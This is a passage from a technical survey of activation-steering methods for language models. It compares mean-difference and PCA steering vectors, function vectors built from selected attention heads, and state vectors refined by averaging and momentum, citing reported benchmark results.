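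One weakness of this comparison is that Im and Li scale the PCA vector to length 1 and try multipliers only up to 3, while the mean difference keeps its natural length. If that length is well above 3, the PCA vector could not have matched the mean difference, even with a perfect direction. The same applies to their test on open-ended questions, where they used multipliers of +1 and −1. For all seven behaviors, GPT-4's ratings of the answers on a ten-point scale differed by less than half a point between the two signs of the PCA vector. The corrigibility plot shows that direction was a problem in at least one case, but scale probably explains part of the overall gap.

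On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviors, by as much as 53 points. A vector fitted to move hidden states from wrong to right can overshoot when they are already right. This matters little for a task the model almost never does zero-shot, but it could be a problem for classification, where zero-shot accuracy is often above 50%.

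### When PCA does better

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite result on three instruction-tuned models. They built vectors that made the model mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense, from 16 prompts per target. Another model judged whether each output showed the behavior and was still readable. They searched over layers and strengths, with a separate range of strengths for each method, which removes the handicap PCA had in Im and Li's tests.

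Their success rates depended on which negative prompt they subtracted. The ordinary negative was a prompt of the same form with neutral content. The matched negative kept the final question and the beginning of the answer but removed the instruction and demonstrations.

| Model | Ordinary negatives, mean | Ordinary negatives, PCA | Matched negatives, mean | Matched negatives, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
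| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1% | 76.9% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4% | 65.0% | 72.5% | 77.0% |

PCA beat the mean difference by 7 to 17 points with ordinary negatives, but by less than 5 with matched ones, and on Gemma matched negatives eliminated the lead. Matching the negatives helped more than changing the estimator. On Gemma, matched negatives improved the mean-difference estimator's score by 26 points, while switching to PCA with ordinary negatives improved the score by 17.

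The last row of the worked example may explain this. Poorly matched negatives add a constant, irrelevant difference to every pair. The mean includes this difference, but centring removes it before PCA, and Ye and colleagues describe their PCA as running on centred differences. If the pairs also vary in how strongly they show the behavior, centred PCA can find the behavior's direction where the mean can't. Well-matched negatives add little constant difference, which would explain why the gap narrows.

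In EasySteer, Xu and colleagues compared PCA with the mean difference on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and the results were mixed. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.55% with no vector, 56.79% with the mean difference and 62.67% with PCA. The mean difference scored about 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than PCA on open-ended answers from the same model, and on both versions with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

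The mean is more commonly used than PCA. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes it as the most established method, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simpler choice, but the toolkit *Dialz* (2025) uses PCA by default.

The mean difference seems the better first choice. Its sign is already determined, it keeps the length of the shift, and it works without true pairs, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means. PCA is worth trying when the negatives are hard to match, or when one direction doesn't seem to be enough and a second or third might help. Computing both estimates takes almost no extra time once the hidden states are stored. If the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the principal direction is near 1, the choice hardly matters. If it is near 0, the principal direction reflects some other difference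 among the demonstrations, and only a test on held-out queries can show whether it is useful.

### Choosing the pairs

Rewriting tasks provide natural pairs because the two texts in each pair share most of their content, which subtraction cancels. For detoxification, Brumley and colleagues made 1,057 pairs by having GPT-4 rewrite toxic sentences politely. For sentiment transfer, they had it shorten 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews to at most 25 words and then rewrite the shortened versions as positive reviews.

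Word-mapping tasks have no such pairs. The difference between the states for "cold" and "hot" reflects temperature, while the difference between "short" and "tall" reflects height. Antonyms are the extreme case because the relation is symmetric. If the demonstrations include both "hot → cold" and "cold → hot", their differences are exact opposites and cancel in the mean. PCA would still return a direction, but neither sign of it would represent "give the antonym".

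Brumley and colleagues therefore constructed the negative half of each pair. For "hot → cold", the positive half was a question-and-answer prompt with "hot" as the question and "cold" as the answer. The negative half kept the question but replaced the answer with a random string of one to five words. Both halves contain the input and the format, but only the positive half shows the mapping. On a capitalization task with Llama 2-Chat 7B, the constructed pairs gave 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25.9% for ordinary input-output pairs and 28.8% with no vector.

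The same construction did badly on rewriting tasks, where it could make the model's text incoherent even at low strengths. Some outputs did little but repeat the answer label "A:". One likely reason is that a sensible answer differs from a random one in much more than politeness. For these tasks, Brumley and colleagues went back to plain pairs, which steered somewhat less strongly but produced far more fluent text.

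Li and colleagues built an in-context vector for text classification as a baseline for I2CL. In each pair, the text to be classified was the negative half and its label was the positive half, for example a film review and the word "positive". This raised accuracy above the zero-shot level, but a label differs from a review in length, format and kind of text, and all of these differences enter the vector. Some of them may help by pushing the model toward a short label, but they don't help it choose the right one.

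For tasks set by an instruction, the pair can be the same query with two different prompts. In their work on reasoning, Liu and colleagues preceded each mathematics problem with a request for step-by-step reasoning in one prompt and a request for a direct answer in the other. The equivalent for demonstrations is the few-shot state minus the zero-shot state for the same query, which is very close to the matched negatives of Ye and colleagues.

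This version also changes where the positive state comes from. A standard in-context vector uses the state at the last token of the finished output, after the model has processed the answer. Across several ways of building the vector, Ye and colleagues found an average success rate of 47.6% with states from the end of a prompt that requested the behavior but contained no answer, and 21.6% with states from the end of an answer alone. On 16 word-mapping tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, states from just before the answer also worked far better than states averaged over text that included the answer.

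The position probably matters most for word-mapping tasks because the model has finished computing the antonym by the time it processes "cold". At the end of a polite sentence, it may still be computing how to continue in the same tone. This fits Brumley and colleagues' finding that in-context vectors are better than function vectors at changing style but worse at precise mappings.

### Signs of a bad vector

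One symptom is that no strength works well. At low strengths the output hardly changes, and at high strengths the text becomes repetitive. Brumley and colleagues found that noticeable gains often required higher strengths, and that the highest strength that kept the text coherent varied widely between tasks. Their best vectors typically had only minor effects on fluency. In the formula for restoring a hidden state's length, every token's state approaches the same direction as $\alpha$ grows, so too high a strength can erase the information that distinguishes one token from another.

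In their classification tests, Li and colleagues searched by hand for the best strength on each of nine tasks. The best value was 0.02 on six tasks but only 0.0001 on AGNews, a news-topic task, where accuracy rose by about 2 points. A best value so close to zero suggests that the vector contained little of use for that task.

Accuracy alone can hide repetitive text. A toxicity classifier would count a string of "A:" labels as a success because it contains nothing toxic. In the tests with random-string pairs, Llama 2's outputs on the detoxification task were non-toxic 96.2% of the time with the vector, compared with 67.2% without it. But Dist-1, which measures how many of the words in a text are distinct, fell from 83.2 to 47.4. Brumley and colleagues did not grade the most repetitive outputs, so the 96.2% excludes them. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an output as a success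 only if it is also readable.

Vectors can also vary greatly with the choice of demonstrations. Brumley and colleagues extracted several in-context vectors for the same task, with the same number of demonstrations and the same strength, and found vastly different effects, especially on sentiment transfer. Small samples are probably part of the cause, since the principal direction of five differences is just a weighted sum of those five. One check is to split the demonstrations in half, extract a vector from each half, and compare the two. If they point in clearly different directions, more demonstrations or better-matched pairs will probably help more than tuning the strength again.

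## Selecting attention heads by causal mediation

Todd and colleagues build a function vector (FV) by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads that measurably help the model produce the right answer. By ignoring the rest of the hidden state, they leave out unwanted content instead of subtracting it.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects the heads by causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding which intermediate steps carry a cause's effect. Here the cause is the set of demonstrations, the outcome is the correct answer, and the possible intermediate steps are the attention heads. MLPs aren't candidates because only attention can move information from the demonstrations to the last token.

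### The procedure

For antonyms in GPT-J, the steps are as follows.

1. Run 100 ten-shot antonym prompts that the model answers correctly. Store every head's output at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the prompts.
2. Run 25 ten-shot shuffled-label prompts. For one that ends in "big →", record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, "small".
3. Run each shuffled-label prompt again, but replace one head's output at the last token with its mean from step 1. Record how much the probability of "small" changes.
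4. Repeat step 3 for every head in the model.
5. Do the same for the other tasks, and average each head's changes over all prompts and tasks.
6. Take the ten heads with the highest averages and add up their antonym means from step 1. The sum is the antonym function vector.

Write $P_t$ for the correctly answered prompts of task $t$. The mean output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

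If $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$ after the shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, the head's causal indirect effect on that prompt is

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of this quantity, first over the set $\tilde P_t$ of shuffled-label prompts for each task and then over the set $T$ of tasks:

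$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

With $A$ as the set of heads with the highest AIE, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Suppose replacing one head's output raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.34 on one shuffled-label prompt and from 0.20 to 0.28 on another. The indirect effects are 0.24 and 0.08, so the head's average indirect effect (AIE) is 0.16. Measured AIEs are much smaller. The highest for any head is about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

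Like a dummy query, the mean in step 3 is meant to keep out information about one particular answer. Shuffled-label prompts suit the test because they differ from the prompts used to compute the means only in lacking the mapping. But when the model can guess a task even from wrong labels, the probability has little room to rise, so that task has less influence on the ranking.

A reported "function vector" may have been computed without selecting any heads. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses the term for the mean few-shot hidden state minus the mean zero-shot hidden state, which is the mean difference from the previous section.

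### The original results

The table shows accuracy when Todd and colleagues added function vectors at a layer about a third of the way through each model. They counted only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

| Model and tasks | Shuffled-label, no vector | Shuffled-label, FV | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 tasks | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
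| GPT-NeoX, 6 tasks | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, 6 tasks | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, 34 other tasks | – | 80.4% | – | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 other tasks | – | 93.0% | – | 74.2% |

In GPT-J, the function vector beat the layer average by 48 points in the zero-shot setting, but much of that gap came from testing both at layer 9, which is a poor layer for the average. The function vector beat the centred average of Jorgensen and colleagues by only about 12 points.

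The lead of function vectors also varies between tasks. In one set of runs on GPT-J, they reached 83.2% on country capitals but only 19.7% on putting verbs into the past tense. Postmus and Abreu's centred mean, with a tuned layer and scale, scored 63.9% on capitals and 83.3% on verbs. Tuning explains some of the difference on verbs, but function vectors are not the best choice for every task.

#### What the vector contains

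Todd and colleagues also projected function vectors onto the vocabulary. The country-capital vector gives city names such as "Moscow" and "Paris", so it might work by making every capital more likely. But the English-to-French vector gives mostly meaningless fragments and still induces translation. The researchers then used optimization to build vectors that matched only the 100 most likely words of each projection. On antonyms, the rebuilt vector scored 4.8%, and the original scored 48.2%.

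Antonyms also rule out the simpler explanation that the vector is a fixed shift from one word's embedding to another's. The relation is symmetric, so the same shift would have to turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", which no fixed shift can do. The vector must therefore trigger computation in later layers, which fits the fact that it has almost no effect when added late in the network.

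Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J, the combined vector was 60% accurate, compared with 15% for the vector extracted from demonstrations of the task and 32% for the demonstrations themselves. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last item into French, where the combined vector was 6% accurate and the extracted one 16%. So extraction from demonstrations doesn't always find the best vector, even within the space that these heads write to.

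### How many heads to keep

Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy stopped improving at about that number for most of 18 tasks, although a few tasks benefited from more. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
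| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

Other studies have mostly used similar numbers of heads. Brumley and colleagues kept 20 in Pythia 6.9B, which has as many heads as Llama 2 7B. *AlgoTrace* (2025), a study of how models reason about graphs, used 20 for Llama-3-8B, 35 for Phi-4 and two Qwen models (4B and 8B), and 45 for 14B Qwen models.

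A small set is enough because few heads have any measurable effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the distribution of AIE scores peaks at zero and has a long tail of high values. Heads beyond the first few dozen therefore probably add more noise than information about the task.

Changing the number of heads also changes the length of the vector, since each head adds a term to the sum. Comparing 10 heads with 40 at a fixed injection strength therefore partly measures the effect of vector length. Averaging the head outputs instead of summing them also changes the length. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) describes averaging the outputs of the top ten heads, which gives a vector in the same direction as the sum but a tenth as long.

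### One set of heads, or one for each task

Todd and colleagues rank the heads once over all tasks and use the same ten every time, so only the means differ between tasks. This is reasonable for GPT-J, where mostly the same heads have large effects on every task. It also saves compute, because a new task needs only the forward passes for its means. The study of visual relations instead picks the top ten heads separately for each relation, such as one object being above another.

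Ranking heads separately for each task can find heads that matter for only one task, but each ranking uses less data. If a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 from prompt to prompt, its average over 25 prompts from a single task has a standard error of 0.02, which is large compared with a top score of about 0.05. With 450 prompts from 18 tasks, the standard error is about 0.005. A single-task ranking therefore needs more shuffled-label prompts than the usual 25, or a check that two halves of the prompts pick mostly the same heads.

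### The cost of testing every head

Each head needs its own forward pass on each shuffled-label prompt. GPT-J has 448 heads, so running 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 201,600 passes, compared with 1,800 for computing the means. A single task takes 25,600 passes on Llama 2 7B and 128,000 on Llama 2 70B.

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) timed the full test of all heads in Llama-3.1-8B at 1.63 prompts per minute on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. At that rate, 450 prompts would take about four and a half hours. Their prompts contained a short instruction instead of ten demonstrations, so few-shot prompts would take longer. The running time is tolerable for a model of this size if one ranking serves all tasks, but it quickly becomes a burden if each of many tasks needs its own ranking or the model is much larger.

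### What testing one head at a time can miss

The AIE measures what a head does alone, while the function vector uses ten or more heads together. These made-up probabilities of the correct answer show two ways in which the difference can matter:

| Outputs replaced | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head A | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Head B | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Suppose heads A and B carry the same signal, and later layers respond only when that signal is strong. Replacing A's output leaves B with its output from the shuffled-label prompt, so the signal stays too weak to produce much of a response. Each head scores 0.02, and the ranking may miss both, even though replacing both outputs together raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.5. If instead either head is enough, both score 0.30 and enter the vector, but the second adds almost nothing and may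 take the place of a head with different information.

Removing heads instead of restoring them would reverse the second error. If only head A were removed, head B would still supply the signal, and vice versa, so both would look useless. Fully solving the problem requires evaluating heads in combination. There are too many sets of ten heads out of 448 to test them all, but one can, for example, fit a weight for every head at once.

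Some heads can also counteract others. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on prompts where the model must infer a numerical rule from four labelled examples. Among the heads that responded to the labels, some supported the correct label ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers"). Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In Pythia-410M, on one type of rule, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it unchanged.

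Wang chose candidate heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so an AIE ranking might select different ones. An AIE ranking should leave out most cancellers because their effects are negative. Averaging over tasks is riskier. One group of heads that suppressed correct answers on a rule task supported them on antonyms, and a head like that could have strong effects on both tasks but an average near zero. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would avoid this problem but would include cancellers in the sum.

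### Ranking heads by relevance

Pham and colleagues replace the head-by-head test with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output for the correct answer and works backward through the network, dividing credit for that output among the components that contributed to it at each layer. As *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains, the total credit stays constant across layers. LRP originally measured how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's decision.

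AttnLRP multiplies each activation by a modified gradient. Ordinary gradients are noisy in transformers, mainly because of operations such as normalization. AttnLRP treats the divisor in each normalization as a constant. It also splits the credit equally between two activations that are multiplied together, such as attention weights and values. The forward pass doesn't change, and the modifications take five lines of code.

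To score head $h$, Pham and colleagues take the relevance $R$ of its attention weight $A^h_{S,j}$ from the last token $S$ to each token $j$ that defines the task. They set negative values to zero and add up the rest:

$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\big(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $J$ is the set of task-defining tokens. For the instruction "Predict the country of the capital city", $J$ contains the word "country". If a head's relevance on three such tokens were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, its score would be 0.6.

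All heads get their scores from one forward and one backward pass, so the method is far faster than measuring AIE:

| Model | AIE, prompts per minute | LRP, prompts per minute | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.57 | 1,542 | 337 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.63 | 1,308 | 803 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.96 | 1,168 | 394 times |

Selecting heads by LRP also gave higher accuracy than selecting them by AIE when one set of 20 heads served all 47 tasks. LRP did better in every model and with both ways of injecting the resulting vector, by up to 19.4 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, vectors for capitalization and translation were useful only with LRP heads. The two methods chose mostly different heads.

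However, when Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the AIE did about as well as LRP. The AIE's weakness therefore seems to come more from averaging over such varied tasks than from testing heads one at a time. For someone who needs vectors for one or two tasks, LRP's main advantage is speed.

The larger uncertainty is whether these results apply to few-shot prompts, since the tests used written instructions with no demonstrations. Pham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models use mostly different heads for the two kinds of prompt. They also marked the task-defining tokens by hand, and a few-shot prompt has no word like "country" to mark. The outputs of the demonstrations are the natural substitute, since function-vector heads attend mainly to them, but it is an open question whether LRP would keep its advantage there.

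Their error analysis matters for any test that scores only the first token of an answer. Of 41 wrong antonyms, 17 were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil", and 9 were probably the beginnings of valid antonyms, such as "imp" for "impolite" when the expected answer was "rude". Counting these 26 as correct would raise accuracy to 96%.

### Adding each head's output where it belongs

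A function vector sums the outputs of attention heads from many layers and is added at a single layer. In GPT-J, the selected heads include one in layer 8 and another in layer 24, but Todd and colleagues usually add the vector at layer 9. The layer 24 head's contribution therefore arrives 15 layers early, and layers that normally never receive it can act on it.

The alternative, which Pham and colleagues call a distributed function vector, writes each head's mean back at its original location, so there is no need to choose a layer. It beat the single sum in all three of their models and with both ways of choosing heads, by up to 15.6 points. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B received "I love Yellowstone National Park." as the question in a question-and-answer template. With the standard vector for translation into Spanish, the model produced only English. With the distributed version, using LRP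 heads, it switched to Spanish after a few words but asked a question about Yellowstone instead of translating the sentence.

Todd and colleagues had already tried nearly the same method in GPT-J and found no overall gain. Adding each mean at its own layer worked better for the past tense, worse for French and about equally well on the other four tasks. The different models or the use of instructions may explain the disagreement. Both versions use the same stored means, so trying both takes little extra work.

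### Ranking heads by deviation from their corpus average

Every attention head produces some output at a colon, whether or not the prompt demonstrates a task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) estimates this typical output from ordinary text and measures how far a head's output differs from it on few-shot prompts.

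The estimate combines two averages over a corpus of about two million tokens. One is $P_t$, the share of attention that the head pays from a colon to tokens of type $t$, such as the word "October". The other is $v_t$, the vector that the head typically copies from tokens of that type. The predicted output $\hat z$, which they call the mean field, and the deviation $r$ on a task are

$$\hat z = \sum_t P_t v_t, \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{X}[z_X] - \hat z$$

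where $z_X$ is the head's actual output at the final colon of few-shot prompt $X$. Heads with the longest $r$ rank highest. For example, if a head's mean output on antonym prompts is (4, 1) and its predicted output is (4, 0), its deviation has length 1. A head with mean output (1, 3) and prediction (1, 0) has a deviation of length 3 and ranks higher, although its output is shorter.

After one pass over the corpus, ranking the heads takes one forward pass per few-shot prompt and no shuffled-label prompts. The deviations can also replace the raw means in the final sum, which applies the mean-centring of the second section to each head separately.

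Adler and colleagues tested both ideas on Gemma-2-2B. They used 20 word pairs per task for extraction and ten heads per vector, ranked heads by AIE separately for each task, and injected every vector at the same layer and scale. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on 120 test answers per task, and its last row is the unweighted average of the six tasks.

| Task | AIE heads, raw means | AIE heads, deviations | Deviation-ranked heads, raw means | Deviation-ranked heads, deviations |
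|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
| Average | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

Adler and colleagues describe the two complete methods as comparable, and their average scores are close, at 38% and 39%. But the deviation ranking fails completely on capitals and currencies, which the averages don't show. The two rankings share only two or three heads out of ten, with the AIE heads in layers 12 to 15 and the deviation-ranked heads mostly in layers 6 to 9. On GPT-J, the rankings share four to seven heads, and the methods tie on every task.

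The length of a deviation measures how unusual a head's output is, not whether it helps the model answer. A head that reacts strongly to the repeated format of a few-shot prompt could rank high without carrying the mapping, and so could one of Wang's cancellers. This could explain why the ranking sometimes produces a useless set of heads, although Adler and colleagues do not identify the cause.

The second column contains the more useful result. With AIE heads, replacing the raw means with deviations improved accuracy on five tasks and made no difference on the sixth, for an average gain of 20 points. The same change never helped with deviation-ranked heads. The best general method in these tests is therefore to choose heads by their causal effect and then subtract the output each head would produce anyway. This method is worth trying, but it is far from established because the tests covered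 only six tasks and one model.

In GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads, neither method produced a working function vector. The deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector apparently conveyed what kind of answer to give without triggering the lookup of the correct capital. In a model this small, a failed injection doesn't necessarily mean the extraction was faulty.

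### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Plum" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Plum" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Function-vector heads also attend to the outputs of earlier pairs, and in GPT-J the two groups partly overlap. Three of the ten function-vector heads score high on the standard test for induction, which uses repeated sequences of random tokens.

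In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure, using the AIE as the function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Function-vector heads tended to lie slightly deeper in the network. The two scores are still related. The typical function-vector head ranks at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranks about as high on the function-vector score.

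This correlation had distorted earlier experiments, in which removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt replaced heads' outputs with their averages over the task data, but when removing one kind of head, they kept any that scored in the top 2% for the other kind. They identified the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still lowered few-shot accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

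Induction heads do matter for a different measure, the drop in the model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. Earlier work also called this drop "in-context learning", which explains much of the apparent conflict. Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change later in training, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction.

Induction scores are easier to compute than the AIE, since they need only random tokens and attention weights, but the small overlap shows that they would select mostly the wrong heads. In Llama 2 7B, the 90th to 95th percentile corresponds to roughly 50th to 100th place among 1,024 heads, well outside the top 20 used in a function vector.

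## State vectors and their refinement by averaging and momentum

A ten-shot prompt contains eleven separators, one in each demonstration and one after the query, but most estimators use only the last. Li and colleagues, who introduced the state vector (a different team from the one behind I2CL), found that averaging over the last seven separators raises zero-shot accuracy considerably. The gain probably comes mostly from averaging out noise, though they describe this and their other refinements as a kind of optimization.

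### The unrefined state vector

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Run a ten-shot prompt that ends with a dummy query and an arrow.
2. At the last arrow, store the attention output of each of the first K layers.
3. Concatenate these outputs into one long vector, $V = a_1 \,\|\, a_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, a_K$.
4. Run the model on a new query and an arrow. In each of the first K layers, replace the arrow's attention output with the stored one, and let the later layers run as usual.

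Li and colleagues choose K for each task on a development set. In Llama 2 7B, average accuracy rises until about layer 14 and then falls.

"In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization" notes that the unrefined state vector is mathematically equivalent to a task vector. The final arrow has the same embedding in the few-shot and zero-shot prompts. Patching in the state vector also gives it the same attention output in layer 1, so the MLP receives the same input and the hidden states after layer 1 match. The same holds for every layer up to K. After layer K, the arrow therefore has the hidden state it had in the few-shot prompt, which is also the result of patching in a task vector at that layer.

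Injecting a refined state vector replaces all the information the arrow could receive from the query in the first K layers, so the arrow's hidden state after layer K is the same for every query. One can compute that state once, store D numbers instead of DK, and patch it in like a task vector. Patching gives the same first answer token as injection, so the refinements are in effect ways to find a better task vector. Later tokens could differ because they can also attend to the arrow in the early layers.

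### Averaging over separators

Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the third arrow in "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, thick →" has the same state as if the prompt had ended there, with two demonstrations and the dummy query "early". Every demonstration's input also serves as a dummy query, so one forward pass gives a state vector at each arrow.

Li and colleagues average the last seven of them:

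$$\bar V = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} V_i$$

Averaging the state vectors is called inner optimization, although it doesn't maximize or minimize anything. It was inspired by the "model soup", which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models.

The last seven arrows of a ten-shot prompt come after four to ten complete demonstrations. Li and colleagues leave out the earlier arrows because the vectors at those arrows performed poorly, having so few demonstrations before them. Averaging over more arrows reduces noise but includes vectors that represent the task less well.

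*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* offers some theoretical support for using several arrows. In its simplified transformers, the vectors at different arrows are likely to be different weighted combinations of the demonstrations, so an average would depend less on any one set of weights. However, every arrow in those transformers can attend to the whole prompt, unlike in Llama 2 and GPT-J.

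### The argument from gradient descent

The other refinement, momentum, comes from an analogy between attention and training that goes back to *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). Li and colleagues develop the analogy in four steps.

**Drop the softmax.** Attention normally uses a softmax function to turn its scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Without the softmax and a constant scaling factor, the attention output at the last arrow becomes

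$$a \approx \Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\, q$$

Here $x'_i$ is the hidden state of demonstration token $i$, $q$ is the arrow's attention query, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the layer's key and value matrices. $W_0$ collects the terms from the new query and the arrow, which are the only terms left in a zero-shot prompt.

**Write out a training step.** Gradient descent on a linear layer $y = Wx$ with loss $\mathcal{L}$ and learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

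$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i^\top, \qquad e_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

If we treat $W_K x'_i$ as the training inputs and $W_V x'_i$ as the error signals $e_i$, the attention output becomes $a = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q$, as if the demonstrations had trained the layer.

If each demonstration adds a training step, the state vectors at successive arrows form a training history, and the change from one to the next is something like a gradient.

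All four steps have problems. The softmax matters because its weights add up to 1, so a new demonstration reduces the weight on the others instead of just adding a term to a sum. The form of $\Delta W$ is also not very informative, since any sum of such products can be called a gradient update if the loss doesn't have to be specified. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that the analogy specifies neither the loss function nor the training data.

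The last step also mistakenly treats $a$ as the trained layer's weights. Even if the analogy holds, $a$ is the layer's output for one particular $q$. Neighboring arrows follow different words, so $q$ and $W_0$ also change between them. The difference in $a$ between the arrows after "early" and "thick" therefore reflects both the extra demonstration and the change of word.

Tests on real language models give the analogy little support. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar et al., 2023) measured whether demonstrations and fine-tuning shift attention outputs in the same direction. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.09 over five datasets, and an untrained model with no in-context learning ability scored the same. On a similar measure for attention weights, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15. The paper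 also notes that gradient descent updates each layer using information from later layers, which a forward pass can't do. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) found that in LLaMA 7B, in-context learning and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to the order of demonstrations and in how they change the model's output distribution.

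Li and colleagues call their derivation qualitative and acknowledge that the state vector has no rigorous theoretical foundation. The refinement could still work for reasons other than those in the derivation.

### Momentum

In ordinary training, momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so that consistent movement builds up and erratic movement partly cancels. Li and colleagues apply this to the changes between neighboring arrows:

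$$E_i = V_i - V_{i-1}, \qquad \hat V = \bar V + \mathrm{opt}(E_2, \dots, E_7)$$

The state vector paper uses a retention rate of 0.5, chosen from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but doesn't give a formula for the function "opt". In the standard version of momentum, the running step is $m_i = 0.5\,m_{i-1} + E_i$, and the last value of $m$ is the output.

This example uses made-up numbers and four arrows instead of seven. The first coordinate represents the task, and the second is a trace of the word before the arrow.

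| Arrow | State vector | Change | Running step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | – | – |
| 2 | (4, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.5 × (2, −2) + (1, 2) = (2, 1) |
| 4 | (5.5, 0) | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 × (2, 1) + (0.5, −1) = (1.5, −0.5) |

The average of the four vectors is (4.125, 0.25). Most of the word trace is gone, but the task coordinate has fallen well below the 5.5 at the last arrow because the average includes weaker vectors from earlier in the prompt. Adding the final step of (1.5, −0.5) gives (5.625, −0.25), with the task coordinate slightly above its value at the last arrow. Momentum here continues a trend, so we can explain why it might help without invoking gradients. In Li and colleagues' plots, the state vectors in Llama 2 7B do shift steadily with the position of the demonstration.

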